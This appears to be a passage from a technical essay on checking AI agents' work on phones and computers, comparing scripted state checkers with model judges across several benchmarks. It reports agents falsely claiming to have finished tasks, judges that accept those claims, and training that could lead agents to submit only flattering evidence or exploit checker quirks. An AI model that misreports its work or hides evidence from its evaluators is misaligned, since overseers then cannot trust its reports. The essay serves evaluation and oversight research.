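Then the evaluator writes the check. Before the run, a program lists every file in the phone's shared storage as a pair, consisting of the file's path and a fingerprint computed from its contents. Let B be this list before the run, A the same list afterwards, and h the receipt's fingerprint. The run passes if

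A = (B ∖ {(Downloads/receipt.pdf, h)}) ∪ {(Documents/receipt.pdf, h)}

after the program has ignored permitted background changes, such as new thumbnails. This one comparison covers all three conditions.

Finally, the evaluator runs the check on cases with known verdicts. The table compares the check with two simpler alternatives.

| What happened on the phone | Correct verdict | Is the file in Documents? | Is it there and gone from Downloads? | Full comparison |
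|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Agent moved the file | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Agent copied the file, then deleted the original | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Agent copied the file and left the original | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Agent deleted the original and created an empty file with its name | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Agent moved the file and deleted another one | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

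The simplest check is right in three of the six cases, the second in four, and the full comparison in all six. With only the first two cases, all three checks would have looked equally good.

The third case tests whether the evaluator is too strict. If the evaluator had also compared modification dates, it might have rejected the copied file. A test with only the "move" command would probably not have exposed this problem, because moving a file usually keeps its date.

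### Matching the check to the request

A check should require exactly what the task sentence requires, including the obvious expectation that the agent leaves other data alone. AndroidWorld's check for merged notes is too strict because it rejects the ".md" extension, which the request doesn't rule out. The command-line check for cheap expenses ignores what happens to the larger ones, so an agent could alter them and still pass.

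When the check and the request disagree, the evaluator can change either one. If the exact file name matters, the request can include it and forbid any other extension. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) treats an answer in the wrong format as a true failure if the request specified the format, and the same reasoning applies to file names.

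Their paper turns lessons from 17 widely used agent benchmarks into a checklist. It separates two properties of a benchmark. Outcome validity means that the checker passes a run if and only if the agent succeeded. Task validity means that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability under test. For checks that read state, the list has three items:

- The accepted results include every state that a successful run can reach.
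- The check covers irrelevant state as well as relevant state.
- The required state is complex enough that a trivial change can't produce it.

The third item is hard to satisfy for a request such as "turn Wi-Fi off", which has only two possible outcomes. An evaluator can partly make up for this by also checking that other settings haven't changed.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks and found problems with outcome validity in seven and with task validity in seven. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, because refusing was the correct response to some requests. Running the checker once on the untouched starting state would have revealed this.

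### Six volunteers and more than 30 bugs

While developing AndroidWorld, Rawles and colleagues divided its tasks equally among six volunteers with programming skills, who performed the tasks, rated their difficulty and looked for bugs. The volunteers found more than 30 bugs, or more than one for every four tasks, and the researchers fixed them. The paper doesn't separate faulty checks from other faults, such as a broken setup or an unclear request.

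The volunteers missed some errors, including the faulty checks that Zhang later found. A person who performs a task once tests only one version of it by one route. Someone who dragged the brightness slider all the way to 255 would have had no reason to suspect that the check rejected 254.

Rawles and colleagues attribute most of the failures in AndroidWorld's human test to misreadings and small mistakes. But when a competent person fails a simple task, the request may also be ambiguous or the check too strict, so the benchmark may have caused some of the failures over file extensions.

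AndroidWorld also supports 92 small web tasks from an older collection, MiniWoB++. The researchers completed each one by hand to confirm it was possible on a phone. They left out 12 others for reasons such as page elements that didn't respond to touch or required movements that were too fast for an emulator.

Zhu and colleagues recommend looking for odd patterns in agents' trial runs, which can reveal faults. If every agent fails an easy task, the task may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on the hard tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut.

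### Running a known solution

A script can repeat the whole exercise after every change to the code, which people won't do. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that does this with their command-line solutions for 103 AndroidWorld tasks. It resets the phone to its starting state, runs each command through the same tools an agent would use, signals that the task is finished and reads the checker's score. The validation fails if a command returns an error or the score is anything other than 1. For information tasks, the solution must compute its answer from the data on the phone, because a stored answer would pass even if the records had never reached the app.

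These solutions also test whether a checker accepts a route that its developers may not have had in mind. But Gu and colleagues selected only tasks whose solution passed, so if a check wrongly rejected a command-line solution, they could have left the task out instead of reporting an error. They also validated the AndroidWorld solutions with one seed, so they could have missed a check that fails only on certain names or dates.

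A checker that accepts a reference solution may still reject the work of an agent that follows the request correctly. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, found this problem in a benchmark where coding agents repair old software or rebuild engineering programs from written specifications. They first ran their reference programs through the checkers. They then solved each case with the method the specification prescribed, measured the accuracy of the results, and found four accuracy limits that the prescribed methods could not meet.

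AndroidWorld's brightness task has a milder version of the same problem. Someone who drags the slider until the app displays 100% might end up at 252 and fail. Testing the check only with a script that writes 255 directly into the settings would miss this failure, because the script would pass every time.

Liu and colleagues logged 28 checker defects, of which 24 made the checker reject correct work and two made it accept incorrect work. They had initially blamed the agent in all but one case. Even a checker written in ordinary code can rely on a self-report. One of the two lenient checks accepted a diagnostic figure that the submitted program reported about itself, when the checker should have recomputed it.

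### When a language model drafts the task

Writing and testing every check by hand is slow, so researchers have tried having language models do some of the work. In an early attempt, Rawles and colleagues described each of AndroidWorld's information tasks in a structured form with fields for the question, the records to plant, the records to exclude and the rule for computing the answer. Once they had written the code for an app, a model could draft a new task by filling in the form.

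The drafts needed human review. The model left out required fields, invented others, generated values that were incompatible with the task, underused the values that were supposed to vary, and wrote questions that were too vague. More complicated forms produced more errors, though Rawles and colleagues give no error counts. They still found that correcting a draft could be quicker than writing a task from scratch.

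A missing or invented field usually causes an error as soon as a program reads the form, but a vague question doesn't, so someone has to read the question as a user would to catch the problem. For example, if the draft asks "How long was my run?" and the app contains two runs, the program will still compute an expected answer, and an agent that picks the other run will fail.

### How Veritas generates checkers

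In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues went further with Veritas, a system in which a language model writes the whole checker. The procedure could apply to any task that leaves a record, including tasks on phones. It has four steps:

1. A program packages the request and the starting data. It leaves out any reference solution, official test or earlier attempt by an agent.
2. A coding agent explores the starting environment and writes the checker.
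3. Another program tries the checker out. If it crashes, or passes a result known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting state, the coding agent gets one chance to rewrite it.
4. Separate code runs the finished checker on candidate solutions. This code shares nothing with the generating side, so the correct verdicts can't leak to the coding agent.

In step 2, the coding agent receives three kinds of guidance. The first is a list of the evidence the checker can read, such as the database before and after the run. If the database can settle a question, the checker must not use the evaluated agent's messages to override it. If no evidence can show whether a requirement was met, the checker leaves that requirement untested instead of using a made-up substitute.

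The second is a library of 19,603 rules, mostly from finance and law, for requirements that the request doesn't mention. For example, company policy may require an agent to get the customer's confirmation before issuing a refund. The coding agent uses the library only when the checker can read a record of what the agent being evaluated did.

The third is a set of nine rules for writing checkers. A run that does nothing or only claims success must fail, and a correct run must pass even if it looks different from what the checker's author expected. Each comparison should be as loose as possible while still distinguishing correct results from incorrect ones.

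A banking task shows why the database takes priority. The agent had to verify a customer's identity, and the system should have recorded the verification. Zhang and colleagues took a correct run and removed the call that created this record, along with its result. The customer still gave her date of birth in the conversation, and a checker written without the extra guidance accepted that as proof and passed the run. The checker from Veritas looked for the database record and failed the run because the record was missing.

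The researchers measured the generated checkers' overall quality by comparing their verdicts with the benchmarks' official ones, using only tasks and candidates that had passed the tests described below. They report agreement as kappa and count a missing verdict as wrong. When all systems used GLM-5.2, Veritas scored 0.79 on τ²-bench and the best of seven ordinary coding agents scored 0.73. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the scores were 0.47 and 0.39. With GPT-5.6-sol as the model, OpenAI's coding agent did better than Veritas on all three execution-based benchmarks where a comparison was possible.

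The generated checkers were mostly too strict. On Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Without the nine writing rules, the model wrote extra conditions that rejected correct runs, which lowered the score on τ²-bench from 0.79 to 0.25. Checkers like these may be useful first drafts, but I wouldn't use them to score agents without testing them.

### How Veritas tests official checkers

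Before using the official verdicts as a standard, Zhang and colleagues had to find out which of them were reliable. They built a set of candidates for each task, much like the rows of the file-moving table: the reference solution, a run that does nothing, near misses and, on some benchmarks, harmless variations. They then applied up to five tests:

- The official checker passes the reference solution.
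- It passes some candidates and fails others.
- If the researchers delete one condition from the checker, the verdict on at least one candidate changes.
- A person reviews every unexpected verdict and decides whether the checker or the candidate is at fault.
- Three repeated runs give the same verdicts.

The third test evaluates the candidates as much as the checker. In the file-moving example, deleting the condition about other files changes only the last row's verdict. Without that row, nobody would notice if the condition were missing or broken.

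Human review matters because a deliberately damaged result may still be correct. On Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, a similar set of scientific tasks, the official tests passed 90 of 279 altered versions of the reference result. In 75 of those 90, the alteration did no relevant damage; it might, for instance, have removed only a printed message. The other 15 were real checker errors, so counting all 90 as errors would have given six times the true number.

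Agents' Last Exam used one model to report suspected faults and a second to try to refute them. The first model made 723 reports, 715 of which cited code that existed. The second could argue, for example, that the first had misread the code, that another check would catch the problem, or that the behaviour was intentional. Any doubt counted as a refutation, which left the 158 reports mentioned earlier.

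The researchers then turned 70 of the surviving reports into solutions and ran them against the checker. The runs confirmed 36 reports and refuted two. One failed to run, and 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in the researchers' environment. The 38 conclusive results suggest that the second model filtered the reports well, but fewer than half of the 158 reached this stage. As a control, the researchers gave the first model one checker written to be correct and one with a planted fault. It found the planted fault and reported nothing on the other checker.

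The table gives the confirmed defects in all six benchmarks. For the last two, the task count includes only tasks on which the reference solution worked, which allowed the researchers to test the checker.

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam (professional work) | 82 | 27 passed a wrong result or failed a correct one |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 146 | 33 passed a near miss, and in 24 more a run that did nothing passed the database comparison |
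| DeepSWE (programming) | 106 | 36 gave full marks to an incomplete solution |
| MCP-Atlas (tool use, scored by a model judge) | 500 | 72 gave different verdicts on identical input, and 47 rejected a correct paraphrase |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 33 | 6 passed a defective result |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 39 | 3 passed a defective result |

These are minimum counts, because a checker can also accept errors that nobody tried. The rows don't rank the benchmarks, because the researchers used detailed knowledge of the code to build candidates in some cases and made generic alterations in others, which are a weaker test.

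### Tasks that change during the run

All of these tests assume that only the agent changes the data. In some newer tasks, something else changes the data during the run, as with the email that arrives partway through the expense claim in OSWorld 2.0. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks of this kind in a simulated workplace. In one, the agent books a clinic appointment, and the booking site changes the session's location without an announcement when the agent starts the booking. The final booking has to be right for the new location.

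An agent that fails may have relied on outdated information. But the location could also have changed before the agent ever saw the old one, or the software might have failed to deliver a page to the model. EnvOS therefore checks five things before any model runs:

- The change happens once, at the intended moment, and affects nothing else.
- What the agent sees matches the data and the conditions of the experiment.
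- A scripted solution can still complete the task after the change.
- A script with the weakness under test, such as never looking at the location again, fails.
- The checker gives the right verdict on correct records, near misses and deliberately corrupted records.

If one of these checks can't run, the task isn't ready to use. The researchers also rerun the scripted solutions on each generated version, because a correct template can still produce an impossible appointment.

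After each run, the evaluator checks whether the run was valid before checking whether the agent succeeded. If the model provider rejects a request, the run doesn't count and the researchers may replace it. If the agent uses up its step budget, the run counts as a failure.

These precautions make the results easier to interpret. Claude Opus 5 completed none of 16 clinic tasks when the final page gave no extra information, 2 when it offered a reminder and a link, and 15 when it showed the current location. Without evidence that the change had worked as planned, a fault in the test could easily have explained the zero.

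While developing the system, Kadu and colleagues found 11 defects in their own tasks and scoring. They found seven of these after the faulty code had already given verdicts on model runs. In one case, the scorer treated a message about the provider's usage limit as a failure by the model. In another, the planned change never happened in three of 12 runs. Not all of the recorded verdicts were wrong, since one of the seven defects affected the labels of five runs but not their verdicts.

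Scripts didn't find every error in the checkers, because real models did things no script had done, such as dismissing a notice from an unexpected page. The researchers had saved detailed records of each run, so they could correct the affected results without rerunning any models.

Kadu and colleagues also tested the finished system on corrupted run records. In one set, which a model designed from the written rules and the researchers built, the system accepted none of the 26 corrupted records as clean. In another set, which a different model designed and built, it accepted 12 of 39 corrupted records and rejected three of 16 valid ones. The researchers dispute 19 of the expected verdicts in the second set, but the difference in results is still a good reason to have someone other than the people who wrote the checker build the test cases.

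### What a benchmark should publish

Zhu and colleagues found reporting shortcomings in all ten benchmarks they assessed. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a study of agents that try to improve on published machine-learning results, shows how a paper can use their checklist. It reports that its code, data and evaluation software have been released, describes its limitations and the variation between runs, and identifies the lack of a comparison with human researchers as its main gap.

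The most basic information to record for a phone benchmark is the version of everything that could affect a verdict (Android, each app, the tasks, the checkers and the model), along with the seeds and step budget. Kadu and colleagues record fingerprints of 29 files or folders and of the software images they use, and their program will not start a run if any of them has changed. This prevents anyone from changing a check partway through an experiment and combining results from before and after the change.

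The checker code should also be public, as AndroidWorld's is, so that outsiders can find faulty checks and propose corrections. Publication makes it easier for developers to tune an agent to a checker's quirks, and an agent might read the code during a run. Evaluators can reduce these risks by keeping the code out of the agent's reach and drawing new seeds for each test. Liu and colleagues hide their checkers from the agents but archive the checkers with the reference answers and complete records of the runs.

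Full run records let other people recheck a verdict or apply a corrected checker to old runs. Besides screenshots and actions, the record should include the relevant files, database rows and settings from before and after the run, saved before cleanup erases them. It should also keep the agent's completion claim separate from the checker's verdict so that readers can count false completions.

The last item is a measured error rate for the checker. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* confirms that all 520 of its task and app pairings have a checker, but it reports no audit of whether those checkers give correct verdicts. A useful audit would review random samples of both passes and failures and publish the error counts separately, because false passes raise a score and false failures lower it.

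Reviewers need to check fairly large samples of passes. If they read 50 and find no errors, the 95% interval for the error rate still extends to about 7%. An agent that succeeds on 90% of AndroidWorld tasks produces about 313 passes in three full trials. Reviewing all of them without finding an error would lower the upper limit to about 1.2%.

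## Model judges compared with state checkers

Someone has to write and test a state checker for every task, and many apps keep their results where no checker can read them. A model judge avoids both problems. It is a language model that receives the request and some evidence about the run, then decides whether the agent succeeded. The same judge can score a text message, a playlist or a food order without new code.

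A judge, however, needs at least one model call for every verdict, while a finished checker takes almost no compute to run. In *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four judges, all using the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B, on 1,409 recorded runs from phones, computers and websites. Usage ranged from about 17,000 tokens (the small units of text and images that a model processes) per run to 173,000 for a judge that made 15 model calls per run.

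### What the judge can see

The simplest judge receives only the request and the final screenshot. DigiRL, a system for training phone agents, includes such a judge. The screenshot may be enough for a task like turning on dark mode, but it reveals little if the agent saves a contact and then returns to the home screen.

Other judges look at more of the run. AutoEval breaks a task into conditions on the screen, which a model then checks. For Jane's message, the conditions might be that her conversation is open and the message appears in it. MemGUI-Bench, another phone benchmark, gives its judge both screenshots and descriptions of the screens.

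Xiong and colleagues tested ZeroGUI, a judge that works mainly from images, with the last two screenshots of each run and then with the last ten. With ten, its accuracy rose from 79.1% to 85.0%, averaged over eight models, and it passed 84.9% of the successful runs, up from 70.7%. But the share of its passes that were wrong stayed at about 15%.

*SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent choose the evidence. When it finishes, the agent submits a list of step numbers. Software retrieves each of those actions and the screen that followed it, and the judge sees these pairs and the agent's closing message. The agent can also take extra steps to get better evidence. After adding a browser extension, for example, it can look for the new icon in the toolbar, because a dialog closing doesn't prove that the installation worked. By the end of training, the agents submitted about 1.5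 pairs per task on average.

A judge can also inspect the device itself. Cui and colleagues built one that works in three stages and stops as soon as it has enough evidence:

1. It reads the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions.
2. If these don't settle the matter, it retrieves earlier screenshots.
3. If it is still unsure, it examines the device. On a desktop computer it can run commands or operate applications. On Android it has no command line, so it taps through the apps as a user would.

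The evaluator in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system for training desktop and web agents, checks an agent's work against several kinds of evidence. For example, if an agent had to export a spreadsheet as a PDF, the recorded actions would show whether it tried, a search of the folder would show whether the PDF exists, and opening the PDF would show whether its contents are right. The evaluator's final report has to link each verdict to the evidence behind it.

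Cui and colleagues tested three of these approaches on the same runs, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both the agent and the judge. The AndroidWorld counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Evidence | Same verdict as AndroidWorld's checker | Judge passed, checker failed | Judge failed, checker passed | Agreement with human labels on OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | 90 of 116 | 14 | 12 | 73.8% |
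| Screenshots and actions from the run | 102 of 116 | 8 | 6 | 84.7% |
| The run, plus access to the device | 108 of 116 | 5 | 3 | 92.9% |

On AndroidWorld, access to the device changed the total by only six runs. Checker errors could explain some of the remaining eight disagreements, since several AndroidWorld checks reject valid results.

Inspection is slow: the judge took an average of 16.5 steps to verify an AndroidWorld task, compared with 23.6 for the agent to attempt it. A judge that operates the phone can also change its state, for example by opening an unread message. Anyone who uses both methods should therefore run the state checker first. NorthCUA's evaluator reduces the problem by saving evidence before the inspection and keeping a separate record of its own actions, so that the agent isn't blamed for the evaluator's changes.

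### Text at the top of a note

A judge can also misread a screen that shows all the information it needs. Xiong and colleagues describe an AndroidWorld task in which the agent had to add "Hello, World!" to the top of a Markor note that already contained a reminder to water the plants. The agent opened the right file and typed the right text but put it below the reminder, so the run failed.

Two judges, ZeroGUI and OS-Themis, passed the run. OS-Themis picks out the milestones in a run and checks each one. Both judges wrote that the new text was the first line, although the final screenshot showed the reminder above it.

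Xiong and colleagues' own judge, AdaptRubric, correctly failed the run. It chooses one of eight general checklists, in this case the one for creating or editing something, then adds up to two checks based on the request, such as whether the new text comes before everything else in the note. The judge did not consider the text's position when it used only the general checklist. With only the specific check, it considered the position but misread the order and passed the run.

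A checker doesn't have to interpret a picture. Before the run, it saves the note's original contents, O. The correct result is then

expected file = "Hello, World!" + line break + O

After the run, the checker compares the actual file with the expected one. The table includes two simpler comparisons and two other possible results.

| Contents of the note after the run | Contains the new text? | Starts with the new text? | Matches the expected file? |
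|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder, then new text (the actual run) | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| New text, then reminder | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| New text only | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Searching for the text gives the same wrong verdict as the two judges. The second comparison gets this run right but would miss an agent that deleted the reminder. The full comparison gets all three right. It should ignore blank lines at the end of the file, because the request doesn't mention them and an AndroidWorld check that required them has marked correct runs as failures.

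### Checkers and judges against human labels

Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on a larger sample in *OpenComputer*, which has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications and checkers that a coding agent wrote. People judged 120 completed runs. The checkers matched the human verdict on 113 of them (94%, 95% interval 88% to 97%), and a model judge matched it on 95 (79%, 95% interval 71% to 86%).

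Both methods used the same list of conditions for each task. The gap was smaller on individual conditions, where the checkers agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%. But OpenComputer tasks have about seven conditions on average, and a run passes only if it meets all of them, so one misread condition can change the verdict.

In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent cells but typed both words into one. The result looks almost right in a screenshot, especially when the grid lines are thin. A checker that reads the two cells finds the mistake.

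The comparison probably makes the checkers look slightly better than they are. Wei and colleagues had excluded 17 tasks with a condition that code couldn't test reliably, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes. They had also debugged the checkers, which had previously agreed with people on only about 85% of the same 120 runs, not far above the judge's 79%.

The evidence from web benchmarks is less favourable to scripts. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks for *AgentRewardBench*, and six experts labelled them. The benchmarks' own rules recognised only 55.9% of the runs that the experts labelled successful, while the best of 12 model judges, which used GPT-4o, recognised 83.1%.

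However, when the rules passed a run, they were right 83.8% of the time. The GPT-4o judge was right 69.8% of the time, and no judge reached 70%. The next table compares the resulting success rates on WebArena.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | WebArena's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
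| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overestimated every agent's success rate, and the rules underestimated it. Both also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts ranked GPT-4o higher. Each agent had about 78 tasks, and the judge's reversal depends on two runs and the rules' reversal on three.

Many of these rules compare text or web addresses, so the results are weak evidence about checks that read a database. The rules for WorkArena, which read records in business software, did not wrongly pass any run in this study.

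### Why judges' scores vary so much

The AgentRewardBench judges use models from 2024 and early 2025, and some later results are much better. *CUA-Universe* (2026), a set of environments for agents that use both the screen and the command line, tests its judge on 16 applications. Without seeing the judge's verdicts, three annotators scored 480 runs it had accepted and 480 it had rejected. Of the accepted runs, 475 were full successes and five were partial successes. The judge agreed with the annotators 97.0% of the time, after weighting for how often it accepts runs in practice.

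Newer judges aren't always this good. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tests judges on the customer-service tasks in τ²-bench. The judge wrongly failed 1.8% of the runs that people had passed, but it wrongly passed 39.9% of the runs that people had failed. If an agent succeeded on half its tasks, this judge would pass about 69% of them. The benchmark's own scoring was closer to the human labels, even though its database checks accept some near misses.

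These percentages measure different things. The 39.9% is a share of failed runs, while the five imperfect runs in *CUA-Universe* are a share of accepted runs. The second kind of figure depends on how often the agent succeeds, just as the false share of completion claims does. Suppose a judge passes 85% of successful runs and 15% of failed ones:

| Agent's true success rate | Share of passes that are wrong | Share of failure verdicts that are wrong |
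|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 4% |
| 50% | 15% | 15% |
| 90% | 2% | 61% |

The judge is equally accurate in all three rows, but its pass verdicts are unreliable when the agent is weak, and most of its failure verdicts are wrong when the agent is strong.

A judge's published score depends on the sample of runs used to test it. *CUARewardBench* (2025) has 272 human-labeled OSWorld runs, 139 successful and 133 failed. Its best judge combines several models and prompts and requires a unanimous vote. When this judge passed a run, it was right 89.8% of the time, and when it failed one, it was right 93.3% of the time. But the sample contains only runs of fewer than 25 steps, and it leaves out tasks that no agent solved and tasks that nearly every agent solved. The 89.8% figure would probably be lower for an agent that rarely succeeds.

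The same judge can agree with people at different rates in different studies. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) cites two tests of the judge from WebVoyager, a web agent. The judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time in one test of 300 tasks and 78.7% of the time in the other. An evaluator using a judge on new phone tasks should check the judge against a hand-labeled sample of runs on those tasks instead of relying on a published score.

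### What each method misses

The best argument for judges is that they can accept a good result that nobody anticipated. One WebArena question asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The benchmark's rule accepts only the words "Acadia National Park", so it rejects a correct answer written as a full sentence ending in those words, which a judge would accept.

Scripts can make enough errors of this kind to be less accurate overall than a good judge. In the OSWorld-Verified audit, all 34 script errors were correct runs marked as failures. The interactive judge disagreed with the same human labels on only about 26 of the 361 runs, but its published rates imply that it passed about 14 runs that had failed.

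Those wrong passes matter most when the evaluator wants to count false completion claims. An agent usually makes such a claim because the screen looked right, and a judge that reads the same screen may make the same mistake.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* reports on 53 τ²-bench runs in which people judged that the agent had made the wrong commitments. Four versions of a model judge each caught six to nine of these runs, while the benchmark's own scoring caught 40.

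The agent's words can also mislead a judge. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that had to filter a list by an ID number. After several failed attempts, it falsely wrote that it had applied the filter. The judge repeated the claim in its reasoning and passed the run. In another case, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent reported that it had found the cereal, but it never bought it. The judge still described the purchase as complete.

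The evidence is mixed on whether hiding the agent's text from a model judge improves its verdicts. Cui and colleagues compared a judge that saw only screenshots with one that also saw the agent's actions and comments. The extra text lowered agreement with people from 86.7% to 85.3% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a weak agent, and raised it from 83.7% to 84.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each change amounts to about four or five runs. As a compromise, their interactive judge uses another model's summary of what the agent observed and did, which leaves out the agent's plans.

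Judges seem especially poor at detecting unwanted changes. Lù and colleagues asked their judges whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could have side effects. One judge, based on the small model GPT-4o mini, was tested with four combinations of evidence. With each combination, only about 7% of its warnings were correct, and it caught between 32% and 76% of the runs with real side effects. A newer model would probably do better, but it still couldn't detect that the agent had deleted a contact off screen.

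### When the agent chooses the evidence

SmartSnap's method, in which the agent selects screenshots as evidence, is better than trusting a completion claim. The agent can write "I turned Wi-Fi off" when Wi-Fi is on, but it can't alter the screenshot recorded after its tap. If that screenshot shows the switch still on, the judge can reject the claim.

However, the agent still decides what evidence to leave out. If it adds Omar to the contacts app but accidentally deletes Jane Moore, it could submit only the screen with Omar's details. That evidence would be genuine, but it would give the judge no sign of the deletion.

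SmartSnap's judge treats anything missing from the evidence as not having happened. This works well for the requested result, because an agent can't get credit for Omar's new entry without showing it. But the judge also misses unwanted changes, such as the deletion, if no screenshot shows them.

An old screenshot can also be misleading. The agent might take a screenshot of Omar's contact entry at step 8, then delete the entry by mistake while tidying up. The screenshot doesn't show whether the contact still existed at the end. A judge that inspects the device, or a checker that reads the end state, would find the contact missing.

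Training could make these gaps worse. The agent earns most of its reward when the judge accepts its proof and loses some for each extra item it submits. Cai and colleagues include this penalty because too much material might overwhelm the judge, but it also gives the agent an incentive to leave out evidence. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces any choice of screenshots that the judge tends to accept.

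The agents improved with this training. Qwen3-8B's success rate on the 138 tasks of AndroidLab, a phone benchmark, rose from 10.1% to 36.2%. A different model judged these final results from the full runs, so the agent's choice of evidence didn't determine its score. But Cai and colleagues chose not to use AndroidLab's rule-based checks, so the figures depend entirely on a model's verdicts.

Evidence selected by the agent can reasonably support a claim about a specific result, but it can't establish that the agent did nothing else. An evaluator could reduce this problem by always adding the final screen and some randomly chosen screens. For a task with stored results, comparing the data before and after the run still gives stronger evidence.

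### Using a script and a judge together

An evaluation can combine both methods and check each condition with the one that suits it. Suppose the request is "Text Jane a polite apology for missing lunch". Code can check that the phone sent exactly one new message to Jane's number. A judge can then read the stored text and decide whether it is a polite apology. The run passes only if both checks pass, so a polite apology sent to the wrong person still fails. OSWorld 2.0 divides its checkpoints between code and a judge in this way.

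Even one fact about the correct result can help. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* includes an evaluator that is given whether each task should change the data. It caught 24 of the 53 runs with wrong commitments, compared with at most nine for the judges. The benchmark's own scoring did better still, but recording this one fact for each task takes far less work than writing a full checker.

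A model judge can also help debug checkers. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 fairly simple tasks and compared each checker's verdicts with those of a model judge. The two disagreed on at least one condition in 159 tasks, and the checker was at fault in 76 of these. An automated procedure repaired 68 of the 76 faulty checkers, most on the first attempt.

One of these faults involved darktable, a photo application. The agent had to import three photos, tag them and give them star ratings. The judge found that the agent had met all ten conditions, but the checker marked the four about the tag as failed. It looked for the list of tags in one database file, but darktable kept it in another. The query returned an error, which the checker counted as a missing tag. A judge that looks at the screen doesn't depend on where the app stores its data, so it can expose this kind of fault after an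 update.

With this method, a judge that misreads a screen could lead someone to "repair" a correct checker. Wei and colleagues don't change the checker when they attribute a disagreement to the agent, and repairs can't change the task or the expected result. Agreement with people rose from about 85% to 94%, which suggests that most of the repairs were sound. The judge isn't used in the final scoring, so a later change to its model can't alter the scores.

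NorthCUA uses its evaluator to supplement the checkers on tasks they don't cover, and the evaluator's reports help select runs for the first, broad stage of training. In the later stages, the agent learns from long demonstrations that have passed a checker. It also learns from its own attempts through reinforcement learning, with checkers scoring whether each attempt succeeded.

Another option is to run both methods on every run and have people review only the runs where the methods disagree. In OpenComputer's sample of 120, the checkers were wrong on seven runs and the judge on 25. The two methods therefore disagreed on between 18 and 32 runs, depending on how many errors they shared. Reviewing those runs would correct every error that only one method made. It would miss runs that both got wrong, so reviewers should also read a random sample of the runs where the methods agree.
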